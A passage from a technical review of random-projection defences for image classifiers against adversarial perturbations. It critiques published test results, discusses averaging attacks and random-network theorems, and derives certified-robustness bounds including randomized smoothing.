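Drawing a fresh subspace therefore gives some protection. An attacker who knows the subspace needs a perturbation of length only about 0.32r*, whereas one who simulates a single draw and then faces a different one needs a perturbation ten times as long. But an attacker who simulates a hundred draws needs a perturbation of roughly the same length as against the undefended classifier.

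With a neural network, the gradient inside the model also changes from draw to draw, so there is no single g to recover. The attacker instead looks for the δ that maximises the average loss over draws. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can use the same procedure of sampling some draws, averaging their gradients, taking a step and repeating. Anish Athalye and colleagues introduced this method, called expectation over transformation, in 2018, and it has become the standard way to evaluate randomised defences. If a test uses only one gradient per step, the defence may appear robust only because the attacker's estimate is noisy. Using 100 draws per step takes 100 times as much computation as using one, but the attacker needs no access to the defender's system.

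### The cost of queries

Defenders can reply that many attackers have no copy of the model and need a query for each sample. Drawing a new subspace for every query makes the returned scores very noisy. Suppose a service projects each query onto a new 300-dimensional subspace and returns the linear score w·Px, with w of length one. For a CIFAR-10 image in which every value is 0.5, the score varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Moving each colour value up or down by 8/255 at random changes the average score by about 0.003. An attacker would have to compare the scores with and without this change about 4,700 times, and average the differences, before the noise was as small as the effect.

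This noise also reduces the defender's accuracy, flipping about 13% of the answers for an unattacked image at distance 1.74 from the boundary. Averaging over draws before answering would improve accuracy but would also remove the noise from the answers the attacker sees.

For the linear classifier, an attacker can also send random noise that doesn't resemble the image and weight each noise vector by its score. About d²/k queries, or 31,000, give a direction with a cosine of 0.71 to w. This is only ten times as many queries as without the projection. The method is less useful against a neural network because distant queries reveal little about the gradient near a particular image.

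Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, tested several randomised defences with a limit of 1,000 queries per image. None uses projection, but like projection, they rely on random variation to hide the gradient. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded against a ResNet-18 classifier on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Square tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack, while Sign estimates the signs of the gradient's entries.

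| Defence | Square, ℓ2 limit 1.0 | Square, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 | Sign, ℓ∞ limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise added to the input | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise added to the output scores | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling of the scores | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% |

Randomness makes attacks harder on this budget, but the protection depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, which allows an ℓ2 length of up to 2.8, the Square attack still defeated input noise on four images out of five, and successful runs took 179 queries on average. The results don't show how the defences would hold up against an attacker with 100,000 queries, and Javeri and colleagues themselves argue that determined attackers can average out the randomness.

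Their own proposal alters the returned probabilities so that the gradient estimated from them points in a misleading direction. The alteration is deterministic, so averaging doesn't remove the error. It cut the success rates in the table to 4.2%, 30.7% and 14.5%. But it leaves the classifier unchanged, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who has a copy of the classifier.

They also ran two adaptive versions of Square on a vision transformer, one averaging ten answers and one reversing direction when progress stalled. Averaging succeeded more often against random scaling (36.2% compared with 23.6%), but reversing succeeded more often against an older deterministic defence (40.5% compared with 21.9%). Averaging found only about half the attack success that reversing did against the deterministic defence, so expectation over transformation is not a sufficient test for every defence.

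### Random networks have adversarial examples too

Randomness inside a network does not by itself remove the small perturbations that fool it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves this using the same concentration of measure that makes random projection predictable.

One of his theorems covers any network whose first layer is random with a rotation-invariant distribution, provided the remaining layers are independent of it and the whole network is odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Consider all rotated copies of an input x. By oddness, the network gives a positive answer on as much of this set as it gives a negative one. In high dimensions, almost every point of the set is close to any subset that fills half of it, so almost every rotated copy is close to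 one with the opposite answer. Because the first layer has no preferred direction, x itself behaves like a randomly rotated copy. For an ordinary fully connected first layer and even d, the network's output at x is zero or changes sign within a distance of

τ‖x‖/√(d − 2), with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32).

A uniformly random projection followed by an odd network that does not depend on the draw meets these conditions for any k. A 90% probability requires τ to be about 9.8, which gives a guaranteed distance of about 4.9 for an image with every value at 0.5, at any resolution. For CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 allows a maximum length of only 1.74, so the theorem doesn't prove that attacks of that size exist. At 224 × 224 pixels, the same limit allows a length of up to 12.2, which is more than the guaranteed distance.

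The convolutional version is less informative about photographs because the dimension in its formula is the number of channels at each position. A colour image has three, too few for a useful bound. A further theorem allows ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, but requires every layer to be random and the number of channels to grow with the input.

Daniely's argument proves that adversarial examples exist but gives no method for finding them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) gives one for random convolutional networks. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of constant length changes the network's answer. For inputs whose values are mostly not close to zero, this length is of order ‖x‖ divided by the square root of the number of input values, which is essentially the smallest possible.

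With high probability, the score at x is at most some constant a, and its gradient there has length at least C. The gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Moving against the gradient over that distance therefore lowers the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The proof of these three bounds assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, smooth activations and a number of channels that does not grow too much from one layer to the next.

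These results describe networks with random weights, and a trained network may behave differently. Dong and Xu's defence, which mixes random filters with trained ones, satisfies neither paper's conditions.

### Do real images meet the assumptions?

Other theorems take the randomness from the data instead of the network. One by Shafahi and colleagues concerns images with values between 0 and 1. If the probability density of a class never exceeds U, and the classifier assigns that class less than half of the space of possible images, then the share of the class that is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an error is at least

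1 − U e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For data spread evenly over all possible images, U = 1, and perturbations of length 1 would affect more than 99% of inputs, whatever the dimension.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* tests whether real image classes are spread out in this way. It measures the smallest box, aligned with the principal directions of variation, that contains all the images of a class. If the box has volume e^(−λd), the density must reach at least e^(λd) somewhere inside it. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. It was also well above zero and rose with resolution for both photographs of food and AI-generated images.

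With λ = 0.80 and d = 3,072, the bound is below zero until ε reaches about 28, the length of a uniformly mid-grey image, so it gives no information about small perturbations of these images. The volume estimates are rough because the original classes had too few images to fill a box in so many dimensions, and the researchers had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class. But even if λ were wrong by a factor of 100, the bound would still be uninformative for perturbations of the size that fooled their classifiers.

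A small volume does not make a class easy to defend. The box around the whole seed collection also shrank, with λ rising from 0.43 to 2.31, so much of the shrinkage probably comes from features all photographs share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. A robust classifier also needs the classes to be far enough apart, which the study did not measure. The theorem therefore does not explain why the study's attacks needed less change per pixel at higher resolutions. Daniely's theorems are unaffected because they hold for any fixed input, however images are distributed.

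## How have defences built on random projection performed in tests?

In published tests, classifiers with a random-projection defence stay far more accurate under attack than the same classifiers without it. But most of the attackers in these tests either ignored the defence or optimised against a single draw of the random projection. A clear warning sign in the results for Random Projection Filters, a defence from 2023, is that the attack suite that should do the most damage does less than a simpler attack. Ordinary random noise gives much of the same improvement.

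The four main systems differ in what they project and in the attackers they faced:

| Defence | What it projects | When it draws | Strongest attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraCIAS (2020) | The input | For each input | Knows the defence, approximates its gradient and averages over draws |
| RP-Ensemble (2021) | The input, once per classifier | Before training | Attacks the undefended network |
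| Random subspace analysis (2022) | The last hidden layer's features | Several draws per image | Attacks the classifier and ignores the detector |
| Random Projection Filters (2023) | Small patches of the input | Anew for the attack and for the prediction | Optimises without averaging over draws |

### Attacks made for a different network

RP-Ensemble is the set of classifiers that Carbone and colleagues train on differently projected data and combine with the original network. They made all the attacked images using the original network alone, with a limit of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST digits, the percentages classified correctly were:

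| Classifier | Clean | One gradient step (FGSM) | Projected gradient descent (PGD) | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.1 | 5.9 | 0.7 | 29.0 |
| With 15 projections to 8 × 8 numbers | 97.5 | 64.8 | 60.3 | 93.1 |
| With 15 projections to 20 × 20 numbers | 98.4 | 57.9 | 55.6 | 95.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small successful perturbation, reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.5% to zero. An ensemble with twelve projections scored 58.8% on the same attacked images, but only 63.0% on clean ones.

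These figures measure how well an attack on one network transfers to others. Resisting such attacks is fairly easy. Carbone and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images attacked with DeepFool, another method of searching for a small perturbation. Those networks scored 83.0% on the attacked test images, more than the original network scored on clean ones. The results do not show what projection contributed, because they include no comparison with an ensemble trained on unprojected images, which might also have resisted these attacks.

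Carbone and colleagues' second method, RP-Regularizer, uses random projections only during training, to penalise large gradients. The trained network is deterministic and receives the whole image, so an attacker could compute its gradients directly, but the tests again used adversarial images made for the original network. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 54–56% on Carlini–Wagner images and about 57% on clean images. Training with the penalty lowered clean accuracy by nearly 20 points.

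The first tests of *GraCIAS*, by Ankita Shukla, Pavan Turaga and Saket Anand, have the same limitation, because the attacks targeted an undefended InceptionV3 network. The attacks could change each colour value in an ImageNet photograph by up to 16 brightness steps, and the defence was then applied to the altered images. Accuracy with the defence was 37.6% after a single gradient step, 42.5% after 40 steps of PGD and 44.3% after 100. Without the defence, both PGD attacks reduced accuracy to zero. The longer attacks probably fitted the undefended network too closely to transfer well.

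Rabhi and Di Pietro (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Neutralization via Data Set Randomization*, train several classifiers, each on data transformed with a different random image, and pick a classifier at random for each query. They call the transformation a projection, but define it by an image rather than a subspace. On MNIST, the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks by at least 89% when the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

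### Detecting an attack from disagreement

In *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, Nathan Drenkow, Neil Fendley and Philippe Burlina leave the classifier unchanged and try to flag attacked images. They record the features in the network's last hidden layer (512 numbers in ResNet-18) and average them over clean images of each class. The detector uses a random matrix to project a new image's features and the class averages to 16 dimensions, then finds the nearest average. It does this with eight random matrices and flags the image if the nearest class differs too often between them.

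The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98. On larger photographs, it was between 0.74 and 0.79 for five of the six attacks and 0.87 for the sixth, which only adds random noise. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.86 to 0.89 for most attacks but only about 0.52 for the one-step attack.

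Drenkow and colleagues did not let the two detectors used for comparison learn from attacked images, as they normally do. With a small set of clean images, the better one scored around 0.55 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. With ten times as many, it scored 0.83 to 0.89, so part of the new method's advantage came from the shortage of data. The test also left out clean images that the classifier got wrong. Such images often lie near the border between classes, where a detector based on disagreement would be most likely to raise false alarms.

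The paper motivates the detector with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, but the detector works only if the projections distort distances. If every projection preserved distances, the nearest class average would always be the same and no image would look suspicious. The lemma as the paper quotes it would require at least 20 dimensions for one image and ten class averages, even at the loosest accuracy, but the detector uses 16. Raising the number of dimensions to 128 lowered the AUC for detecting PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 0.96 to 0.92.

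This also suggests that an attacker could evade the detector by continuing after the classifier's answer changes, until the features are close to the average of the wrong class. The predictions from random projections would then agree on that class. The tested attackers had no reason to do this because they were trying to fool only the classifier. Drenkow and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

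### Random filters and a suspicious reversal

Dong and Xu replace 48 of the 64 filters in the first layer of a ResNet-18 with random ones. With the usual 3 × 3 filters, each colour patch has only 27 values, so projecting it onto 48 random filters does not reduce its dimension, and the k/d rule predicts no loss. Any protection must come from training or from the attacker's uncertainty about the filters.

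One defence combines randomly drawn filters with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked versions of its training images. The attack uses one draw of the filters, and the network then learns with another. Testing also uses one draw for the attack and another for the network.

The main tests use PGD and AutoAttack, both with perturbations limited to 8/255. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, including improved forms of PGD and the query-based Square attack, and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. For a deterministic network, accuracy should therefore be lower under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. The table gives accuracy under each attack for adversarially trained networks, with and without random filters. The last three rows come from Dong and Xu's supplement.

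| Network and data | No random filters: PGD | No random filters: AutoAttack | Random filters: PGD | Random filters: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 52.16 | 47.69 | 61.27 | 64.38 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 28.71 | 24.48 | 37.37 | 42.88 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.06 | 52.24 | 63.71 | 68.71 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 55.32 | 51.83 | 57.00 | 59.91 |
| SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 47.29 | 42.06 | 62.99 | 69.06 |
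| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 48.40 | 44.17 | 61.09 | 64.41 |

AutoAttack is the stronger attack on every network without random filters but the weaker one on every network with them. The same reversal occurs in three more comparisons in the supplement, which vary the normalisation or the training method. The reversal is largest for SqueezeNet, a very small network that ranks as the most robust of all. For comparison, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a much larger deterministic network, adversarially trained with synthetic images, reached about 74% accuracy against AutoAttack at this limit.

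This is probably because AutoAttack stops too early. Once a perturbation fools the network, the suite records a success and does not try its remaining attacks on that image. With random filters, the success may depend on the particular filters drawn, and the next draw may restore the right answer. Plain PGD takes all its steps even if the image is misclassified partway through, so it tends to push the image further into the wrong class.

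The results for DeepFool support this. It moves an image just across the nearest boundary, and in these tests it had no limit on the perturbation's size. It reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 without random filters to 0.35% on CIFAR-10, but the network with random filters still scored 79.43%. An attacker who may change the image without limit can fool any classifier that responds to its input, so the second figure must reflect a failure of the attack. (The Carlini–Wagner attack tells us little here, because it left even the network without random filters at 78.46%.)

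The remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already used against randomised defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). AutoAttack has a version for such defences that averages gradients over 20 draws. None of the attacks described in Dong and Xu's paper or supplement averages over draws. They ran PGD for up to 100 steps, but the extra steps made little difference to any of the randomised networks. Noisy gradients could explain that too, since extra steps help little if each one goes partly in the wrong direction.

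The gradients were still of some use to the attack, since PGD reduced the defended network's accuracy to 24.53% when Dong and Xu raised the perturbation limit to 20/255. An averaging attack at 8/255 would probably reduce accuracy below the published 61%, but these tests do not show by how much.

### How much comes from training, and how much from projection?

Dong and Xu also tested two simpler kinds of randomness in the same adversarially trained network. One adds random noise to the inputs of its layers, and the other multiplies its features by random numbers. The first row below comes from a single run, and the others are averages over five runs.

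| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 81.84 | 52.16 | 47.69 |
| With additive noise | 81.16 | 57.60 | 62.14 |
| With multiplicative noise | 82.93 | 59.42 | 63.95 |
| With random filters | 83.72 | 61.19 | 64.63 |

A network without adversarial training usually scores close to zero against PGD at this limit, so adversarial training accounts for most of the 61%. Random filters added nine points, and multiplicative noise alone added seven. Against AutoAttack, random filters beat multiplicative noise by only 0.7 points. Their advantage was larger in other tests, at nearly five points on CIFAR-100 and eight points over the better kind of noise for WideResNet under AutoAttack.

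Even the small advantage on ResNet-18 depends on tuning. Dong and Xu penalised the size of the trained filters in the same layer as the random ones more heavily than usual. With the usual penalty, accuracy under AutoAttack was 60.04%, lower than with either kind of noise. The number of random filters matters less. Making a tenth of the first layer random, or about six filters, gave 58.26% accuracy against PGD, two thirds of the full gain. The gain under AutoAttack almost disappeared when the random filters were deep in the network (accuracy was 48.06% with them in the fourteenth layer).

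Dong and Xu did not test random filters without adversarial training. The available comparisons suggest that most of the gain over adversarial training comes from randomness in general, and a smaller part from the particular form of the random filters. It is unknown how much of either part would remain under an averaging attack.

### Later tests of random filters

Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, asked whether the filters have to be random at test time. They trained eleven ResNet-18 networks, each with its own random filters fixed in advance, and let them vote. For comparison, they took a network of Dong and Xu's kind and let it vote 30 times with fresh filters. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

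| Classifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven networks with fixed filters | 86.03 | 63.02 | 66.96 |
| One network, 30 fresh draws | 85.80 | 62.49 | 65.91 |

The fixed networks do slightly better, although eleven separately trained networks might beat a single network by voting, whatever filters they used. AutoAttack again leaves higher accuracy than PGD, even on the fixed networks. Their vote is deterministic, so lucky draws at test time cannot explain this. But a majority vote has no useful gradient, so an attacker has to target a substitute, such as the average score or a single network, and a poor substitute could produce the same pattern. In either case, these tests are too weak to establish how robust the classifiers are.

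In *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Joy Dhar, Nayyar Zaidi and Maryam Haghighat put random filters throughout a diagnostic network and add noise to the parts that weigh its features. They call the filters static, but their training procedure redraws them between the attack and the prediction, as Dong and Xu's does. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a limit of 4/255.

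| Defence in the network | Skin lesions | Tuberculosis X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.58 |
| Noise only | 48.27 | 73.39 |
| Random filters only | 60.65 | 82.24 |
| Both | 65.58 | 90.47 |

Here the filters contribute more than the noise. But a score of 0% would be very unusual for an adversarially trained network, so the first row probably had no adversarial training. If so, the gains in the rows below it include the effect of that training. The attack was also crude, because its step size of 10/255 is larger than the whole perturbation allowance, so each step moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its permitted range.

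The full system scored 78.6% on skin lesions under AutoAttack, well above its score under PGD. The AutoAttack score is higher because Dhar and colleagues used it as a black-box test, generating the attacks on a different network, ResNet-101. The score therefore measures robustness to transferred attacks. As in the earlier tests of random filters, none of the attacks they describe averages over random draws.

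### The defence that faced an averaging attack

*GraCIAS* did face one. For each image, the defence makes 10 to 60 copies, blurs each with a random 7 × 7 filter, and projects the image onto a subspace built from the copies. The subspace keeps only enough of the leading directions to explain a randomly chosen 60–95% of the variation among the copies. The unmodified classifier then receives the projected image.

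A short derivation shows what this does. If h₁, h₂, … are the filters and ∗ stands for filtering, any combination of the copies of an image x satisfies

a₁(x ∗ h₁) + a₂(x ∗ h₂) + … = x ∗ (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …).

The right-hand side is the original image after a single 7 × 7 filter, so the output is one filtered version of the attacked image, however complicated the draw. The perturbation is filtered in the same way. The subspace has at most 49 dimensions, because a 7 × 7 filter has 49 entries. A uniformly random subspace of that size would keep about 0.025% of the energy of a 256 × 256 colour image, far too little for a classifier to recognise anything.

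Shukla and colleagues tried three attacks that take account of the defence, again on InceptionV3 with a limit of 16 steps:

| Attack | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| Averages gradients over 100 runs | 40.19% |
| Treats the projection as if it left the image unchanged when computing gradients | 19.65% |
| Combines both | 19.1% |

Shukla and colleagues conclude that averaging fails to capture the randomness. The derivation suggests that the attacker may instead have used a poor approximation of the defence. Every output is a filtered version of the image, so an attacker could compute gradients through a typical blur rather than ignore the filtering. Shukla and colleagues do not report such an attack, but even the attacks they ran more than halved the 44.3% from the first tests. The defence also lowers accuracy on unattacked images, by 16% for InceptionV3 and 23% for ResNet-50. In a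 smaller test on CIFAR-10, retraining the network recovered eight points.

Averaging attacks have been effective against defences based on noise. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) used CIFAR-10 to test a version of the Square attack that averages several answers at each step. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against noise in the inputs, and about 70% of the time against noise in the output scores or the internal features.

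### What the papers prove

None of the four main papers proves that its defence resists attacks of a stated size. Drenkow and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma only as motivation. Carbone and colleagues do the same, although most of the projections in RP-Ensemble have too few dimensions for the lemma to apply. The version they quote requires more than 352 dimensions to preserve distances among the 60,000 MNIST training images, and only the ensemble's largest projections, with 400 dimensions, meet that condition.

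Carbone and colleagues also offer a proof that the two versions of RP-Regularizer become equivalent as k grows, but it relies on a bound on how much of an input a random projection removes, and that bound conflicts with the beta law. For d = 3,072 and k = 300, the bound implies that the chance of losing more than half of the energy is below 10⁻²², whereas the average loss is about 90%. The error comes from treating the angle between the input and a random direction as uniformly distributed, when nearly all such angles are close to 90 degrees in high dimensions.

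Dong and Xu prove that, with enough random filters, a layer approximately preserves the inner product of two inputs. This supports their claim that the filters only slightly reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but it isn't evidence of robustness, because such a layer preserves the perturbation too.

The theorem in *GraCIAS* bounds the distance between the subspaces built from a clean image and from its attacked version, but not the change in the classifier's answer. It also requires the filtered copies of the image to be linearly independent. Shukla and colleagues argue that the copies are dependent only in pathological cases, but any set of more than 49 filters of size 7 × 7 is linearly dependent, which makes the copies dependent too. If the number of copies is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 10 to 60, it exceeds 49 for about a fifth of images, and the bound for those images is infinite.

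Ahmadi and colleagues prove a robustness result that assumes the randomised classifier is already robust. If, for most inputs, the classifier gives a wrong answer with probability below ½ − η on every allowed perturbation, then a majority vote over enough fixed draws is also right on every allowed perturbation of most inputs. The number of draws needed is (100/η²) ln(N/q), where N is the number of allowed perturbations and q is the accepted risk. For CIFAR-10 images with whole-number brightness values and a perturbation limit of 8/255, N can be as large as 17³⁰⁷². The experiment used eleven draws, whereas the theorem requires about 87 million for η = 0.1 and q = 1%.

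## Can random subspaces give a guarantee that holds for every perturbation?

A classifier that averages its scores over all k-dimensional subspaces has a guarantee that holds for every perturbation, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. Averaging over a few public, perpendicular subspaces gives the same guarantee, so it comes from the averaging and doesn't depend on secrecy. However, the bound that keeps an attacked image's score close to the clean one also keeps the scores of different images close together, which weakens the guarantee. Practical certificates need something besides projection, such as added noise or deleted pixels.

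### Averaging over every draw

Take two classes, and for each projector P let f_P(Px) be a score that is positive for "A" and negative for "B". The defender may train a separate score for each subspace. Suppose no score ever changes by more than L times the change in its input, and let F(x) be the average of f_P(Px) over all uniform draws. Then for any x and any δ,

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ L × (average of ‖Pδ‖) ≤ L√(k/d)‖δ‖.

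The last step holds because an average length is at most the square root of the average squared length. F contains no random draw, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing δ last, and the bound is a "for all" guarantee.

The answer therefore cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius, |F(x)|/(L√(k/d)). For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072 and k = 192, √(k/d) is 1/4. If L = 1 and F(x) = 0.2, the certified radius is 0.8, four times what the same F(x) and L would give without the √(k/d) factor.

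However, the bound applies to any two inputs. If F gives opposite answers to two clean images 10 units apart, then |F(x)| + |F(x′)| is at most 10L√(k/d), so their certified radii add up to at most 10. The factor √(k/d) cancels, so the limit is the same as for a classifier that sees the whole image.

For the linear score w·Px, L is ‖w‖ and F(x) is (k/d)w·x, so the certified radius is √(k/d)·r*, which is r*/4 in this example. Averaging restores the original classifier, so the true distance to the boundary is still r*, four times the certified radius. The general bound can hardly be tightened, though, because if the score is the length ‖Px‖, F changes at almost the maximum rate the bound allows when x moves directly away from the origin.

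### The same guarantee from public subspaces

To get the same constant without randomness, split any orthonormal basis of the full space into m = d/k blocks of k vectors, and average one score per block. Let P₁, …, P_m be the projectors onto the blocks. Together the blocks contain all of δ, so the squared lengths ‖P_jδ‖² add up to ‖δ‖². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lengths themselves add up to at most √m‖δ‖, and the average score changes by at most

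(L/m) × √m‖δ‖ = L√(k/d)‖δ‖.

With k = 192, this takes 16 scores, and the blocks can be 16 fixed groups of colour values. The attacker may know all of them. The defender can also compute the average over these blocks exactly, but would have to estimate the average over all random subspaces.

Suppose the defender estimates F from N hidden draws and every score lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent bounded numbers, limits the error to √(2 ln(2/q)/N) except with probability q. The defender has to allow for this error twice, when measuring the clean score and when answering the attacked input. With N = 10,000 and q = 0.1%, each error is at most 0.039, so an estimated score of 0.2 gives a certified radius of 0.49 instead of 0.8. With 1,000 draws, the two errors together can exceed the score, so there is no certificate.

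This calculation requires fresh draws for each answer, because the attacked input must be independent of them. If the attacker can learn a fixed set of draws, the constant becomes L√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of the N projectors. For a single subspace, λ is 1, so there is no gain. For 16 independent random subspaces of 192 dimensions, λ is about 0.23 by random-matrix theory, which gives a constant of 0.48L. This is worse than the 0.25L from sixteen perpendicular blocks. Ahmadi and colleagues prove a theorem on majority votes that covers fixed draws, and they also show how to fix the randomness in a procedure that computes certificates.

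### Randomized smoothing

All of these bounds need a value for L, which for a neural network is often enormous or unknown. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by adding noise. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues introduced its first guarantee, and Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the tight version in 2019. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use it as follows:

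1. Make 100 copies of the input, add independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every entry, and run an ordinary classifier on each copy. The most common answer is the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the candidate wins.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Otherwise abstain.

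Moving the input by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that return the candidate class with probability p on noisy copies of x, this probability drops most for one with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. It drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). This bound holds for any network. In effect, the noise makes Φ⁻¹(p) a score with Lipschitz constant L = 1/σ.

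For example, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 give a radius of 0.58. With σ = 0.5, p must be 0.99975 to certify a radius of 1.74, which covers every change of up to 8/255 per colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. The number of samples also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, p is only about 0.99993 and the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. More noise raises this limit but lowers accuracy. In Xia and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-110 trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images scored 76.2% on clean images with σ = 0.25 and 66.4% with σ = 0.5.

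A defender could smooth inside each random subspace and average the values of Φ⁻¹(p). With L = 1/σ, the averaging bound multiplies the radius by √(d/k) at a given score. But projection shrinks the differences between images by a factor of about √(k/d), so σ has to shrink by the same factor to keep the noise from obscuring the images more than before, and this cancels the gain in radius.

Smoothing is weaker against ℓ∞ limits when the dimension d is high, because an ℓ2 radius R covers an ℓ∞ limit of only R/√d. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 1.91, which covers 8.8 brightness steps for a CIFAR-10 image but 1.25 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) proves that other noise distributions have the same weakness. For ℓp limits with p above two, the largest certifiable radius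 shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion and suggests combining smoothing with dimension reduction.

### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Xia and colleagues' method, dual randomized smoothing, uses two public blocks. It divides every 2 × 2 square of pixels along its diagonals, so that each of two sub-images gets half of the pixels. It smooths a classifier on each sub-image and picks the class with the largest total probability. If p₁ and p₂ are the lower bounds for that class, the certified radius is

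(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

To change the answer, the attacker must perturb the two halves by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). These lengths add up to at most √2‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))/√2, which gives the formula for the radius. When p₁ and p₂ are equal, the radius is √2 times that of ordinary smoothing with the same σ and probability.

The table gives certified accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Each entry is the better result from two noise levels, which were lower for the dual method. "Consistency" is a training method that rewards the classifier for giving the same answer on different noisy copies of an image.

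| Data and training | Smoothing | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy images | Ordinary | 76.2% | 42.4% | 22.2% |
| | Dual | 83.4% | 50.2% | 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | Ordinary | 75.5% | 57.2% | 36.3% |
| | Dual | 77.8% | 59.2% | 37.2% |
| ImageNet, noisy images | Ordinary | 67.0% | 48.4% | 38.0% |
| | Dual | 70.6% | 52.0% | 38.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | Ordinary | 64.8% | 54.0% | 42.2% |
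| | Dual | 69.2% | 58.4% | 44.1% |

The largest reported gain at radius 0.5, from 57.8% to 67.9% on CIFAR-10, came from a version that removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. This version recombines the two noisy halves for denoising, so the theorem does not cover it, because the theorem requires each classifier to see only its own half. Xia and colleagues justify recombining the halves by arguing that an attack on the classifier has little effect on the denoiser, but they assume this rather than prove it.

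They also report certified accuracy of up to 29% at radius 2, where ordinary smoothing scores zero. But with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, ordinary smoothing can't certify any radius beyond 1.91. A fair comparison at radius 2 would use more noise for ordinary smoothing.

The method also does not remove the dependence on dimension. Xia and colleagues contrast an upper bound on the radius that falls as 1/√d with one that falls as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the numbers of entries in the two sub-images. For equal halves, the second expression is 2√2/√d, so the bounds differ only by a constant. For a linear classifier whose evidence and weights divide evenly between the halves, the dual certificate equals r*, the same radius that ordinary smoothing gives. The measured gains must therefore come from how networks respond to noise and missing pixels.

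Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use a single subspace, which they fit to the data. The columns of their frame A are the first k principal components of the training images, the perpendicular directions along which the images vary most. The classifier computes the k coordinates Aᵀx, adds noise to them, and rebuilds an image for the network to classify. If smoothing certifies radius R for the coordinates, the answer is the same for every δ with

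‖Aᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder that includes perturbations of any length perpendicular to the subspace, but a perturbation inside the subspace can leave the region at length R. The proof works for any orthonormal frame, including a random one that the attacker knows. However, projecting onto a uniformly random subspace would discard most of the image, while 620 principal components capture 99% of the variance in CIFAR-10.

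Because the region has no single radius, Pfrommer and colleagues measure its volume within the cube of valid images, which has volume 1. Their lower bound on the volume gives these medians for correctly classified images:

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Median certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|
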